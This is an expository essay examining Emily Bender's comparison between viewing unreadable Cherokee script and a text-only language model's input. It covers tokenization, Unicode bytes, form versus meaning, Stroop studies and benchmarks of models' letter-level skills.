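# Unfamiliar scripts as an analogy for what a text-only language model sees

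## The Cherokee example and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict text. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a program that learns only from text can have any access to what the text means. Several thought experiments in this dispute put a person in the program's position by giving them writing they can see but cannot read. The version with Cherokee, a Native American language with its own script, comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the claim that language models understand language.

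Bender gave the example in *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, an episode of the machine-learning podcast Gradient Dissent that its host, Lukas Biewald, released on 9 September 2021. She had been distinguishing between a word as a string of characters and a word as a string of characters together with a meaning. A language model, she argued, gets "only the sequence of characters". To help Biewald imagine this, she asked him to name a language he did not speak.

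He chose Mandarin. He could not read it either, but he read Japanese, which shares some characters with it. So Bender proposed to "go further away" and asked whether he read Cherokee. He did not. She told him that looking at a lot of Cherokee text "would be a better model for what the computer is doing" than looking at English, because with English "you can't help but get the meaning part". Mandarin was "kind of in between" for him.

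Bender ranks three experiences that one particular person could have and puts Cherokee closest to the machine's situation. She does not claim that the match is exact, or that a model has an experience of looking at anything. The ranking also depends on the reader, since someone who grew up reading Cherokee would need a different example.

The Cherokee example removes the meaning that fluent readers add to text without noticing. Bender compared language to a keyboard, which a typist forgets about until a key sticks. An English speaker who looks over the text that went into an English model understands it while reading, and may easily suppose that the model received the meaning as well as the letters. Later in the interview she made a related point about output, that people are "too willing to make sense of language" and build a context in which a machine's sentences seem meant. That may well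 be right, but it needs its own evidence, because the Cherokee page illustrates what goes into a model and doesn't explain why its output reads so well.

### Cherokee, hanzi and kanji

A script is a writing system, and a language is what people write in it. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count about 7,000 languages and more than 150 scripts, which means that many languages share a script. One language can also have several scripts. For example, Cherokee speakers write the word for apple as ᏒᎦᏔ in their own script and as *svgata* in Latin letters (Ishida, 2024, *Cherokee Orthography Notes*).

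The Cherokee script is a syllabary, a script whose characters stand for syllables. According to *Americas*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's international standard for encoding text, a Cherokee man named Sequoyah invented it between 1815 and 1821, and it settled at 85 letters. Most of them stand for a consonant plus a vowel, as in ᏣᎳᎩ, *tsa-la-gi*, the Cherokee name for the language and the people. People use the script for letters, recipes, diaries and social media posts. Few of Bender's listeners can probably read it, since Ishida puts the number of speakers at around 2,000 and the Unicode Consortium gives about 20,000 native speakers.

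Hanzi, the characters of written Chinese, by contrast, usually each stand for both a syllable and a word or meaningful part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin quote a Chinese sentence about two trees beyond a garden wall that breaks off just before naming the first tree. Two likely continuations are 松树 ("pine") and 桃树 ("peach"). In both, the first character gives the kind of tree and the second means "tree".

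Kanji are characters that Japanese borrowed from Chinese. Japanese writers use kanji mainly for nouns and for the stems of verbs and adjectives. They write grammatical endings and most recent foreign words in kana, two further sets of characters that stand for sounds. Many kanji have more than one pronunciation. The characters 松 and 桃 mean pine and peach in both Japanese and Mandarin, but a Japanese reader says *matsu* and *momo* where a Mandarin speaker says *sōng* and *táo*. Biewald could therefore have found a peach tree in a Mandarin sentence without knowing any spoken Mandarin. He could also have misread a word such as 先生, which means "teacher" in Japanese but usually "Mr" in modern Mandarin.

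Recognising a few characters might tell him the topic of a sentence but not what it says about that topic. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, presented a Japanese sentence to a lecture audience. One of her glosses translates only the content words: teacher, boy, girl, Pokémon, like. From those a reader can tell roughly what the sentence is about, but not whether the boys or the girls like Pokémon more. The full gloss adds the small grammatical words, which show that, according to the teacher, girls like Pokémon more than boys do.

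For Bender's purpose, Biewald should not be able to work out even the topic, because he would have got it from his knowledge of Japanese and not from the Mandarin text. She guards against this in a related thought experiment about a library of Thai books. *Trip to library* (2025), a blog post, quotes her as asking for a language the reader does not speak, in a "non-ideographic" script the reader does not know. "Ideographic" is a loose term for hanzi, which record words and syllables rather than ideas independent of language, but excluding them keeps the reader from recognising characters learned through another language.

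Both the Cherokee language and its script are unfamiliar to Biewald, but a reader can know a script without knowing the language, or the reverse. Someone who doesn't know Cherokee can recognize every letter in *svgata* without knowing that it means "apple". The reverse is true of English written in the Deseret alphabet, which officials of a university in what is now Utah devised for the language in the 1850s. Hardly any English speaker today can read it, but anyone who had a chart of the letters could soon sound out the words and understand them. So not knowing the language is the main obstacle in Bender's example. The unfamiliar script removes a smaller source of clues, because in Latin letters a reader would spot names and borrowed words even in a language they had never studied.

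### How a model learns from text alone

In the interview, Bender defined a language model as a system, such as GPT-3 or BERT, "where its training data is a whole bunch of text" and where the training task is to predict words in that text. The most common kind is trained to predict the next word. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could follow. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. If the program adds "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

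A model learns to produce good probabilities through training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reduces training to guessing, checking and updating. For the line "Mary had a little lamb", the model first receives "Mary" and computes a probability for each possible next word. The training program compares the result with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, so that "had" would get a slightly higher probability another time. The model then receives "Mary had", for which the correct answer is "a", and the process continues through the rest of the line and billions of others.

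The size of each error has a simple measure, the loss, which in the usual version is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word:

loss = −ln *p*(correct word)

If the next word in the phrase about thanks is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Training lowers the average loss over the whole body of text. Nobody has to label the data or explain a word, because the text contains both the context and the word that follows it. The model learns that "lamb" is a good continuation of "Mary had a little" without being shown a lamb or a picture of one.

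Jurafsky and Martin liken the procedure to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a person guesses an English passage one letter at a time and hears the right letter after each mistake. In Shannon's sample, the player needed to be told R, E and A, and then guessed the rest of "reading lamp" without an error. But that player knew English, and knew that people keep lamps on desks to read by. If Biewald played the same game in Cherokee, he would start with only the shapes of the letters, which is closer to where a model starts.

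Some models, including BERT, learn to predict words missing from the middle of a passage rather than words at the end. A text-only language model can be of either kind. It is trained only on text, and its training task is to predict missing or following pieces of that text. The chatbots that most people use fit this description only in part. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages of training after the prediction stage. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of answers where a person or another model has chosen the better one, and then on problems with answers that a program can check. A judgment that one answer is better than another is more than additional running text, so a claim about text-only models does not automatically apply to chatbots. In her February 2026 lecture, Bender still described GPT-3 and similar models as systems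 whose "only input is form".

### Form, meaning and communicative intent

"Form" is a technical term there. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) defines both "form" and "meaning". Bender wrote this 2020 position paper with the computational linguist Alexander Koller after a series of arguments on Twitter about whether language models understand. She later condensed their definitions for a lecture, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*. Form is the observable side of language: marks on a page, pixels or bytes, movements of the speech organs. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language.

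For the most part, that something is a communicative intent, which is whatever a speaker or writer is trying to convey. Bender and Koller put this in the notation of set theory:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of all expressions and I is the set of all communicative intents. E × I contains every possible pair (*e*, *i*), and the meaning relation M is the set of those pairs in which the expression *e* conveys the intent *i*. Understanding an expression means working out the right *i* from *e* and its context.

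They add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their standing meanings, the meanings they keep by convention from one use to the next. An exchange that Bender quotes in her 2026 lecture shows how standing meaning differs from communicative intent. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other answers yes. The first concludes that the second thinks the umbrella is a good idea, and the second objects that they said no such thing. The standing meaning of "yes" here is only that it is raining. Whether the second person also meant it as advice depends on their communicative intent, which the standing meaning doesn't settle.

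Bender and Koller concede that meaning is hard to define and offer a working definition, as general as they could make it. But the definition settles in advance that facts about how forms relate to other forms, such as the fact that "lamb" often follows "little", do not amount to meaning, however many there are. Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn similarity of meaning from such facts, but they regard that similarity as a weak reflection of actual meaning.

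Jurafsky and Martin use "meaning" more broadly, and hold that some aspects of it can come from text alone. A reader who does not know "difficult" may work out that it means something similar to "hard" after seeing both words used with "hill" and "decision". I see no contradiction between this and Bender and Koller's position, since a learner could recognize that similarity without connecting either word to an actual hill.

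### Input, learning or finished model

Bender's remarks to Biewald could apply to several stages of a model's development and use. When she speaks of what a model "is seeing", she means its input, and for input the comparison is sound. The model receives strings, in practice as numbered pieces called tokens, without the associations that an English reader brings to them.

Her other phrase, "what the computer is doing", is less clear. It might refer to learning, but Biewald would learn almost nothing from leafing through some Cherokee pages, while Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A fair human counterpart would have to study Cherokee texts for a very long time with no outside help. Bender recognizes that learning raises its own problem. In the same interview, she explains that the thought experiments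 of Alan Turing and John Searle start from a complete system, whereas her own with Koller, about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable, concerns whether a learner could come to understand at all.

The phrase might also refer to a trained model in use, where the resemblance is weakest. Biewald could not add one plausible word to a Cherokee sentence, but a trained model can continue an English sentence in good English for pages. The dispute is over whether that skill involves any grasp of meaning. Readers can therefore judge the comparison only once they know whether it is with the text that goes into a model, the process of learning from that text, or the model that results.

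## What a person sees in a script they cannot read

Bender's comparison depends on the claim that an English speaker who looks at English "can't help but get the meaning part". If readers could switch off their understanding, Biewald would not need Cherokee, because he could look at an English page and treat it as rows of shapes.

### Reading against one's will

Psychologists have tested a narrow version of this claim for about ninety years. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) asked 100 students to name the colours of 100 items on a sheet as fast as they could. On some sheets the items were solid squares of red, blue, green, brown or purple. On others they were colour words printed in a colour other than the one they named, so a student who saw "red" in blue ink had to say "blue". The students took 63.3 seconds on average for a sheet of squares and 110.3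 seconds for a sheet of words, an increase of 74%. The words' meanings were useless for the task, but they slowed the students by nearly half a second per word.

Stroop also tested the reverse task, in which seventy students read colour words aloud in black ink and in conflicting colours, in either order. The conflicting ink added only 2.3 seconds per hundred words, which Stroop did not consider a reliable difference. So a reader can ignore the colour of a word much more easily than the word itself. Practice helps somewhat, as another group of students became about a third faster over eight days of naming the ink colour of conflicting words.

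The delay alone does not prove that the students understood the words. They may only have had to hold back a habit of saying printed words aloud, and Stroop himself described the cause as a habit. MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect*, reports that words more relevant to colour interfere more with naming it. That relevance depends on what a word means, so readers must have understood at least that much of the meaning. But the delay isn't a pure measure of meaning. *What Klein's "Semantic Gradient" Does and Does Not Really Show* treats it mainly as a sign that people read words automatically, and separates the conflict between the tasks of reading and colour naming from the conflict between a word's meaning and the colour it is printed in.

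Hypnosis research comes closest to making an English reader see English as Biewald sees Cherokee. Experimenters tell highly hypnotizable people that the words in a Stroop task will look like gibberish or meaningless characters. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* (Palfi, Parris and colleagues, 2022) reports that this suggestion cuts the interference roughly in half, and independent laboratories have replicated the result. However, *Application of the ex-Gaussian Function to the Effect of the Word Blindness Suggestion* concludes from response times that the suggestion probably does not make anyone blind to words.

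In their own experiments, Palfi and colleagues left out hypnosis and asked people to look away from the word or blur their vision. Both strategies reduced the interference substantially. This qualifies Bender's "can't help" only a little, because these people avoided the word by not looking at it properly, and nobody can study a text that way.

The compulsion to read comes with learning a language. Colour words in a second language interfere too, and *Stimulus and Response Conflict from a Second Language* (2023) studied this in people who knew the language poorly and in people who had only just begun to learn it. *Basic processes in interference paradigms*, a French doctoral thesis, found that words from a previously unknown language begin to interfere once people have learned them well enough. Interference is generally stronger in a bilingual person's first language, but it does not always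 increase with skill. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing* notes that in some studies of children, poor readers showed as much interference as good ones, or more.

The Cherokee word for red is ᎩᎦᎨ, *gi-ga-ge*. If someone wrote it in blue ink, Biewald could presumably name the ink color about as easily as he could name the color of a blue square, while a fluent reader of Cherokee would hesitate.

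All of this evidence concerns single, common words. A tired reader can finish a page of English without understanding it, so people probably can't help recognizing words but don't automatically understand whole passages. Recognition is enough for Bender's purpose, because a reader who recognizes a word already adds meaning to the characters that a model receives.

### What remains on the page

Someone who cannot recognise a single word still sees a good deal. On a page of modern Cherokee, Biewald would find spaces between words, punctuation he knows from English, and ordinary digits. He might notice that one character turns up in nearly every line, or that several paragraphs open with the same word. A number such as 1838 in the middle of a sentence would probably be a year.

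The layout would give him an idea of the genre. A short heading above a column of short lines, many beginning with 1, 2 or ½, is likely to be a recipe. A page with a date at the top and one or two words alone on the last line is probably a letter. He could sort a pile of Cherokee papers into recipes, letters and newspaper articles and get most of them right.

Common words are harder to pick out in Thai and Chinese, because writers normally leave no spaces between words. A stranger to either script cannot tell where one word stops and the next begins.

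Some of these clues are patterns within the text that anyone could find by patient counting. Bender told Biewald that the frequencies and lengths of words might suggest that a language uses separate short grammatical words where another would put endings on its nouns and verbs. To get from these patterns to meaning, she said, a person has to guess what the text describes and use knowledge of the world.

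Recognizing the clues about genre already requires some of that knowledge. Biewald can spot a Cherokee recipe because he has seen English ones and knows that people write recipes in order to cook. He didn't learn this from the Cherokee characters. He would also know, before looking at any of them, that the page was writing and that somebody had meant something by it. Even without the meanings of the words, a human reader therefore still has a literate adult's knowledge of documents, which is more than the "sequence of characters" that Bender wanted Biewald to imagine.

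### Scripts that are partly legible

Biewald's Japanese would have helped him with parts of a Mandarin text and misled him about others. The characters 手紙 ("hand" and "paper") are the ordinary Japanese word for a letter, *tegami*, but in Chinese they mean toilet paper, *shǒuzhǐ*. Similarly, 汽車 means a steam train in Japanese and a car in Chinese, and 勉強 means study in Japanese but, in Chinese, doing something reluctantly or forcing someone to do it.

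These mistakes differ from plain ignorance because someone who has never learned any Chinese characters knows that they can't read 手紙, while the Japanese reader already has a meaning in mind and may have no reason to doubt it until the rest of the sentence stops making sense. How often this happens depends partly on where the text comes from. Mainland China simplified many characters in the twentieth century, changing 汽車 to 汽车 and 手紙 to 手纸, so a Japanese reader there loses some helpful clues along with the misleading ones.

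English speakers have a similar experience with Cherokee, except that for them only the shapes are familiar. ᏣᎳᎩ, the Cherokee name for the language, looks much like GWY, but its middle letter, Ꮃ, stands for "la". Ꮋ, which looks like H, stands for "mi", and Ꭱ, which looks like R, stands for "e". An English speaker who tried to sound out a Cherokee word from these resemblances would get nearly every syllable wrong.

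Familiar shapes can even make it harder to see what is on the page. Cherokee has two letters that look like W to an English reader, Ꮃ for "la" and Ꮤ for "ta", and two that look like R, Ꭱ for "e" and Ꮢ for "sv". A newcomer who reads them as W and R will merge characters that a Cherokee reader keeps apart, and any count of how often each character occurs will be wrong.

The resemblance goes back to Sequoyah, a silversmith who neither read nor spoke English but had seen white people use marks on paper to send each other messages. By the usual account, he began by making up a sign for every Cherokee word, and gave that up when there were too many signs to remember. He then noticed that Cherokee words are built from a limited set of syllables and made a sign for each syllable. He took some of the shapes from English print and gave them new sounds, since he did not know the English ones.

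Sequoyah took a set of shapes from English pages, along with the idea that marks can record speech. He supplied the sounds and words from Cherokee, which he had spoken all his life. His case fits Bender's view that looking at a script is not enough to learn the language behind it, but it is weak evidence because he was not trying to learn English and had no reason to study which English letters tend to follow which.

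### Skill with form alone

Animals can learn that kind of fact about English. In *Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)*, Grainger, Dufau and colleagues (2012) trained six baboons to tell four-letter English words from non-words. A baboon saw a string such as LAND or TELK on a touch screen, then touched a cross or an oval to classify it. A correct answer earned dry wheat. After a month and a half, the baboons had learned between 81 and about 308 words each, and they distinguished words from 7,832 non-words with nearly 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

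The baboons had two kinds of clue, neither involving meaning. Words reappeared far more often than non-words. Grainger and colleagues had also chosen words whose pairs of neighbouring letters are common in English, and had built the non-words from rare pairs. The baboons appear to have used some of this distributional information, meaning facts about which forms occur next to which others and how often. They did better on words with more common letter pairs. All six were also less likely to reject a word they had never seen than to reject a non-word, which they could not have done by memory alone.

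The baboons did poorly with new words, however. Linke, Bröker and colleagues (2017), in *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations?*, found that the baboon with the largest vocabulary classified 44 of 80 new words (55%) correctly in its final 10,000 trials. They also doubt that the animals learned anything about letters. Their computer model, which does not represent letters, breaks each string into small visual features, such as edges and their directions, and learns by a simple rule which features go with "word" and which with "non-word". The model reproduced the baboons' successes and many of their mistakes.

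Pigeons can do the task too. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* reports that four pigeons learned between 26 and 58 words each and handled new words about as well as the baboons did. On the other side of the dispute, *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons* trained artificial neural networks on images of the same strings and found that the networks learned to represent letters in order.

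The dispute about the letters hardly matters for the question of meaning, because no one in it supposes that a baboon that picked out LAND was thinking of land. An English speaker doing the same task would find it almost impossible not to think of land, and could easily assume that knowing the word helped them get the answer right. The baboons show that the task can be done without knowing what the word means. However, telling LAND from TELK is much simpler than continuing an English sentence.

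Adults also pick up patterns in meaningless strings. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had students memorise strings of familiar letters that followed hidden rules. The students could then sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules, with accuracy well above chance, although they could not fully explain the rules. Given enough time with Cherokee text, Biewald would probably also come to sense that some sequences look right and others look odd, but he might still not know the word for apple.

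Nigel Richards, a Scrabble player from New Zealand, won the French-language world championship in 2015 without speaking French. He had spent nine weeks memorising the official French Scrabble dictionary, according to DW's *The French-language Scrabble champion doesn't speak French* (2015). In the final he beat a native speaker from Gabon, successfully challenged one of his opponent's words, and then thanked the audience through a translator. WGBH's *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French* (2015) quotes his friend Liz Fagerlund, a former president of the New Zealand Scrabble Association, as saying of the words that he "won't know what they mean".

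Richards won the French title again in 2018. In November 2024 he won the Spanish title after studying the word list for a year. Graham-McLay (2024), in *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world Scrabble title*, reported that he lost one of his 24 games. The runner-up, who does speak Spanish, won 18. Fagerlund told Graham-McLay that Richards can take in a block of words "as a picture" and recall them easily.

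Scrabble suits this kind of knowledge because a word is valid if it is on the list. A player who knows every valid string loses no points by not knowing what the strings mean. Fluent speakers do have an advantage because they already know thousands of the words, but a player with a good enough memory can overcome it. Richards also had a head start, since he reads the Latin alphabet and many French words are spelled the same as English ones.

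Richards showed that someone can beat fluent speakers at a task with words while knowing hardly any of the meanings. But he learned from different material than a language model does. The French dictionary gave him a list of words without sentences, so he couldn't learn from it which words follow which. Fagerlund doubted that he could hold a conversation in French, and he had no way to learn how from a list. A text-only model learns from billions of words in the order in which people wrote them. His victories are therefore little evidence of how much meaning someone could recover from running text.

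### Unfamiliar to whom

No one alive could read some ancient scripts until scholars deciphered them, but every living script has readers, and these thought experiments fail for them. Someone who reads Chinese and pictures a page of it to imagine text without meaning will understand the page, for the same reason that Stroop's students could not ignore the word "red".

Chinese has long been the standard example of a script the reader doesn't know. In the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) object to this choice in a footnote in the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. They call it tendentious to present a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible, and say that doing so implies "a strong Western bias" that at the very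 least calls for reflection.

The objection doesn't affect the logic of Searle's argument. Searle imagined himself in the room and he knew no Chinese, but any language the person inside doesn't know would work as well. The objection is fair about the audience, though, because readers who don't know Chinese can follow the example without effort, while a very large number of others have to imagine not knowing a language they know.

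Bender avoided the problem by choosing her example to suit Biewald, but the same criticism would apply to Cherokee if it became the usual example of unreadable writing.

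## What a text-only model receives

Someone who can't read the word ᏣᎳᎩ ("Cherokee") still sees three shapes. A language model receives the same word as a short list of whole numbers. A program called a tokenizer makes that list from the word as the computer stores it.

### From characters to bytes

The Unicode standard gives every character a number, its code point. The letters of ᏣᎳᎩ have the code points 5091, 5043 and 5033, which programmers write in base 16 as 13E3, 13B3 and 13A9. A text file consists of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so each of these code points needs several bytes.

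UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, gives each basic Latin letter one byte and other characters two to four. To encode a Cherokee letter, a program writes the code point as 16 binary digits and cuts them into groups of four, six and six. It then puts 1110 in front of the first group and 10 in front of each of the others. For Ꮳ the groups are 0001, 001111 and 100011, so the bytes are

11100001 10001111 10100011

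or E1 8F A3 in base 16. Ꮃ becomes E1 8E B3 and Ꭹ becomes E1 8E A9, which makes nine bytes for the word. The English word "tree" takes four bytes (74 72 65 65), and the Chinese 树, which also means "tree", takes three (E6 A0 91).

The bytes offer different clues from the shapes. An English speaker may confuse Ꮃ with W, but their bytes (E1 8E B3 and 57) have nothing in common. The letters of ᎩᎦᎨ (*gi-ga-ge*, "red") don't look related, but their bytes differ only at the end (A9, A6 and A8), because Unicode lists syllables with the same consonant side by side. This similarity is a by-product of how Unicode orders characters. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of how programs divide up text, notes that Unicode's creators wanted to represent a huge variety of content and had no linguistic goal beyond that.

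### From bytes to tokens

A model could read one byte at a time, but the sequences would be very long. Most developers shorten them with byte-pair encoding, which joins bytes that often occur together. At the start, every possible byte is a token. The program finds the most common pair of adjacent tokens in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new token, and counts again. In English, *t* and *h* soon become *th*, and later *the*. The process stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers.

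Common words therefore tend to become single tokens. "Tree" is very likely to be one token in any vocabulary built largely from English, as is 树 in one built from plenty of Chinese. Rarer words and characters stay split into smaller pieces. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has to split uncommon Chinese characters such as 祯. It can always do this because its vocabulary keeps the 256 single-byte tokens as a fallback.

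If a tokenizer has no longer token that fits any part of ᏣᎳᎩ, the word becomes nine tokens, one for each byte. The numbers then depend on the order in which the developers happened to list the bytes. Zhang and colleagues describe that order for three models. For two of them, it gives these results:

| Letter | Sound | Bytes | Token numbers in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | Token numbers in Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
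| Ꮳ | *tsa* | E1 8F A3 | 225, 143, 163 | 157, 237, 96 |
| Ꮃ | *la* | E1 8E B3 | 225, 142, 179 | 157, 236, 111 |
| Ꭹ | *gi* | E1 8E A9 | 225, 142, 169 | 157, 236, 102 |

A tokenizer built from a sample that included some Cherokee might combine the bytes E1 and 8E into one token, or have a token for a whole letter, and so need fewer than nine tokens. Measurements suggest that this seldom helps much. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) ran translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible through four tokenizers. Cherokee needed on average 13.6 times as many tokens per written character as English. Since an English token covers about four characters, this is roughly three tokens per Cherokee letter, or about one per byte.

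This ratio overstates the extra price that a Cherokee user pays, though Fukui treats the two as equal. A Cherokee letter stands for a syllable, so ᏣᎳᎩ has three letters where *tsalagi* has seven. A fairer comparison counts tokens for the same content. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with the tokenizers of the time and found that Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script.

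How finely a tokenizer cuts a script depends on the tokenizer as well as the script. Zhang and colleagues measured how many bytes an average token covers in web text:

| Language | Bytes per character | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Chinese | 3 | 4.37 | 4.51 | 4.22 |
| Thai | 3 | 10.28 | 2.87 | 6.66 |
| Georgian | 3 | 4.72 | 2.19 | 1.48 |
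| Amharic | 3 | 1.90 | 1.13 | 1.12 |

The bytes per character are for the main letters of each script. A token of Thai covers more than three letters in Qwen3.8 but slightly less than one in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. So Qwen3.8 receives the books in Bender's imagined Thai library in chunks as long as short words, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash receives them in pieces of letters. A token of Amharic covers little more than one byte in all three models. More text in a language helps a tokenizer learn longer chunks, but *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that giving tokenizers the same content in every language hardly reduced the differences.

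### From token numbers to embeddings

Each token's number is an arbitrary label, like the number on a coat-check ticket. The model uses it to look up a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model can calculate with. In Qwen3.8-27B, the table has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each.

If someone shuffled the token numbers and reordered the rows of the embedding table to match, the model's calculations would all come out the same. The list of token numbers therefore contains only the order of the tokens and which ones are the same. A person could get the same information from Cherokee text by numbering each distinct character and keeping only the list of numbers.

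After the lookup, the lists pass through a series of layers, often dozens. At each position in the text, a layer computes a new list from the current list at that position and the lists at other positions. In a model that predicts the next word, those other positions are all earlier in the text. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

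### A reader has shapes and a model has none

In Bender's example, Biewald would see the curves and strokes of the Cherokee letters, which a text-only model does not receive. The model could learn exactly as much from Cherokee text if every letter had a different shape, as long as the bytes stayed the same.

A text-only model doesn't receive the shapes of Chinese characters, which can hint at their meaning. The characters for pine (松), peach (桃) and tree (树) share the left-hand component 木, which on its own means "tree" or "wood". Someone who knew no Chinese could notice the repeated component and might guess that the three words have something in common. If each character is one token, the three token numbers don't show the resemblance. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) observes that mainstream Chinese models discard this visual structure.

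A language model doesn't have to receive text as token numbers. In *One Image, No Tokens*, Xiang and Guan (2026) trained a model to predict the next Chinese character from a picture of the preceding 256, arranged in a square grid. At its best, it chose the right character 42.9% of the time, against 35.5% for a similar model that read token numbers. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the picture-reading model was also trained to name the characters in the picture. The advantage did not carry over directly to English, whose letters don't hint at meaning as the shapes of Chinese characters do. So developers choose whether a language model receives the shapes of characters, and leaving them out probably makes it worse at predicting Chinese.

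In *A blind spot for large language models* (2023), Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues argue that people who say a model learns from "text" or "language" are describing the training data as it looks to them. Someone who types "cat" sees letters and can hear the word in their head, while the model gets a token number. Zimmerman and colleagues call the missing part supradiegetic information, by analogy with film music that the audience hears and the characters don't. It includes the shapes of letters and the sounds of syllables, to the extent that a model cannot work them out from which tokens occur together.

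In a 2023 test, ChatGPT was given the names of a Sumerian king and a Sumerian goddess in cuneiform, then the same names without the signs for "king" and "lady" and the sign that marks a deity. It gave much the same descriptions both times, and seemed to describe signs that were no longer there. Anyone who could see the signs would have noticed the mistake. Cuneiform is a hard case, though, because little text about it exists and one sign can have many readings.

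Bender says that a model's only input is form. She and Koller count bytes as form, along with marks and sounds, so a model does get form, but not the marks that Biewald would look at or the sounds that a Cherokee speaker would hear.

A text-only model can learn some of what it cannot see or hear from text, because people describe the shapes of letters, publish pronunciation guides and put rhymes at the ends of lines. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that never received any audio, has an organized internal representation of speech sounds and uses it to find rhymes. The model arranges vowels differently from phoneticians, who arrange them by tongue position. Its knowledge of sound can also be incomplete. According to *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of Chinese phonology, a model may recall how two words are pronounced and still struggle to judge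 whether they rhyme.

### Tests of the look of language

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) introduced the H-Test, an attempt to measure what models miss because they can't see or hear language. The test is named after a puzzle about the symmetry of the letter H. It has ten tasks, each with a hidden rule that divides strings into two groups. In one task, all the strings in group A are palindromes, such as "wow". In others, the group A strings contain a stray capital letter, end with a punctuation mark or consist of words that rhyme. The model gets 50 sorted examples, without the rule, and then has to sort 200 new strings, of which it would get about half right by guessing.

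People scored 100% on the tasks. Six models trained only on language averaged between 44.8% and about 60%, and most were close to chance. Lee and Lim found that the usual remedies didn't work. The largest Llama 2 model did worse than a smaller one (44.8% against 49.2%), extra examples made little difference, and asking models to reason step by step generally lowered their scores. Training GPT-3.5 on a thousand examples per task did not significantly improve its performance.

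Two newer models that had also learned from images did much better. GPT-4o averaged 75.0% and Claude 3 Opus 76.2%, and GPT-4o got 94% on palindromes. Lee and Lim also tested LLaVA, an open model made by adding vision to a language model, and it scored only 54.9%, so learning from images may not be enough to explain the higher scores. They wrote that they could not explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did so well.

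I doubt that the H-Test measures blindness to shapes. A palindrome depends on the order of the letters, not their appearance, and a blind person can find one in Braille. Capital letters have their own bytes, and a full stop is usually its own token. The input contained the information needed for most of the tasks, but the models of the time failed to infer from examples which feature mattered. Tokens make some of the tasks harder, because a model that receives "wow" as one number must have learned its spelling elsewhere.

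Models now do well on several similar tasks when told the rule. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on six tasks with letters and strings. Four of the tasks were counting the characters in a word, checking whether a word contains a given letter, recognizing a palindrome and picking the longest of several strings. With four worked examples, the models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results on these four tasks. The best model overall was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that takes only text. Its published average implies about 99% on the four tasks, so a model can evidently recognize palindromes without image input.

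Tokenization still affects how well models handle individual characters. In *SyntaxBench*, nearly all the significant differences between random letters and English words of the same length favored the random letters. Tokenizers cut random letters into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English, so more of the individual letters are visible in the input. No model could reliably copy the passage between two given character positions in a long document, and the best scored 6.75%. Older and smaller models are much weaker even on short words. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several were close to chance at counting letters.

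*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model whose embedding for each token includes the token's spelling. Its score for counting letters rose by 14.8%. Even with the spelling in its input, the model never managed to write a word backwards, and usually wrote it forwards instead.

Puzzles whose answers depend on what letters look like are a better test of knowledge of actual shapes. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, used 60 such puzzles, written in words and mostly new. One asks the solver to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. Judges rated the answers from 1 to 5. A hundred people averaged 2.85, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. The models worked entirely in words, and GPT-5's average fell to 2.04 when it did little reasoning before answering.

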